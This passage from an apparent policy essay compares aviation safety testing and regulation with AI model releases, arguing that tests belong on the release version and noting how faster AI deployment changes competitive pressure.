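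The British rule about using a fresh cabin would also make sense for AI. Anthropic did much of its biological red-teaming on an earlier snapshot of its new model, and later training can change how a model behaves. Developers should repeat at least the most important tests on the version they intend to release, with the safeguards customers will get.

Limited capacity and regulation can slow rivals in both aviation and AI. A chip shortage restricts AI companies much as full factories restrict Airbus. A regulator recently embarrassed by one company may also demand more of all of them, as OpenAI found when officials limited GPT-5.6. But aircraft makers usually know which tests they have to pass, even if the regulator later adds more, while AI companies in June 2026 did not.

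Development times differ much more between aviation and AI. Boeing had started its jet programme before the Comet crashed, and nobody could design a competitor to the DC-10 in five weeks. An AI company may have a nearly finished model that it could release within days. The aviation cases give little evidence about whether a rival would skip the last few weeks of testing, because aircraft makers seldom had that choice.

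Another difference is that Airbus had to build an aircraft for each new customer, while an AI company with spare chips can serve thousands of new customers with the same model on the day they arrive. A dangerous fault in that model would reach all of them just as quickly.
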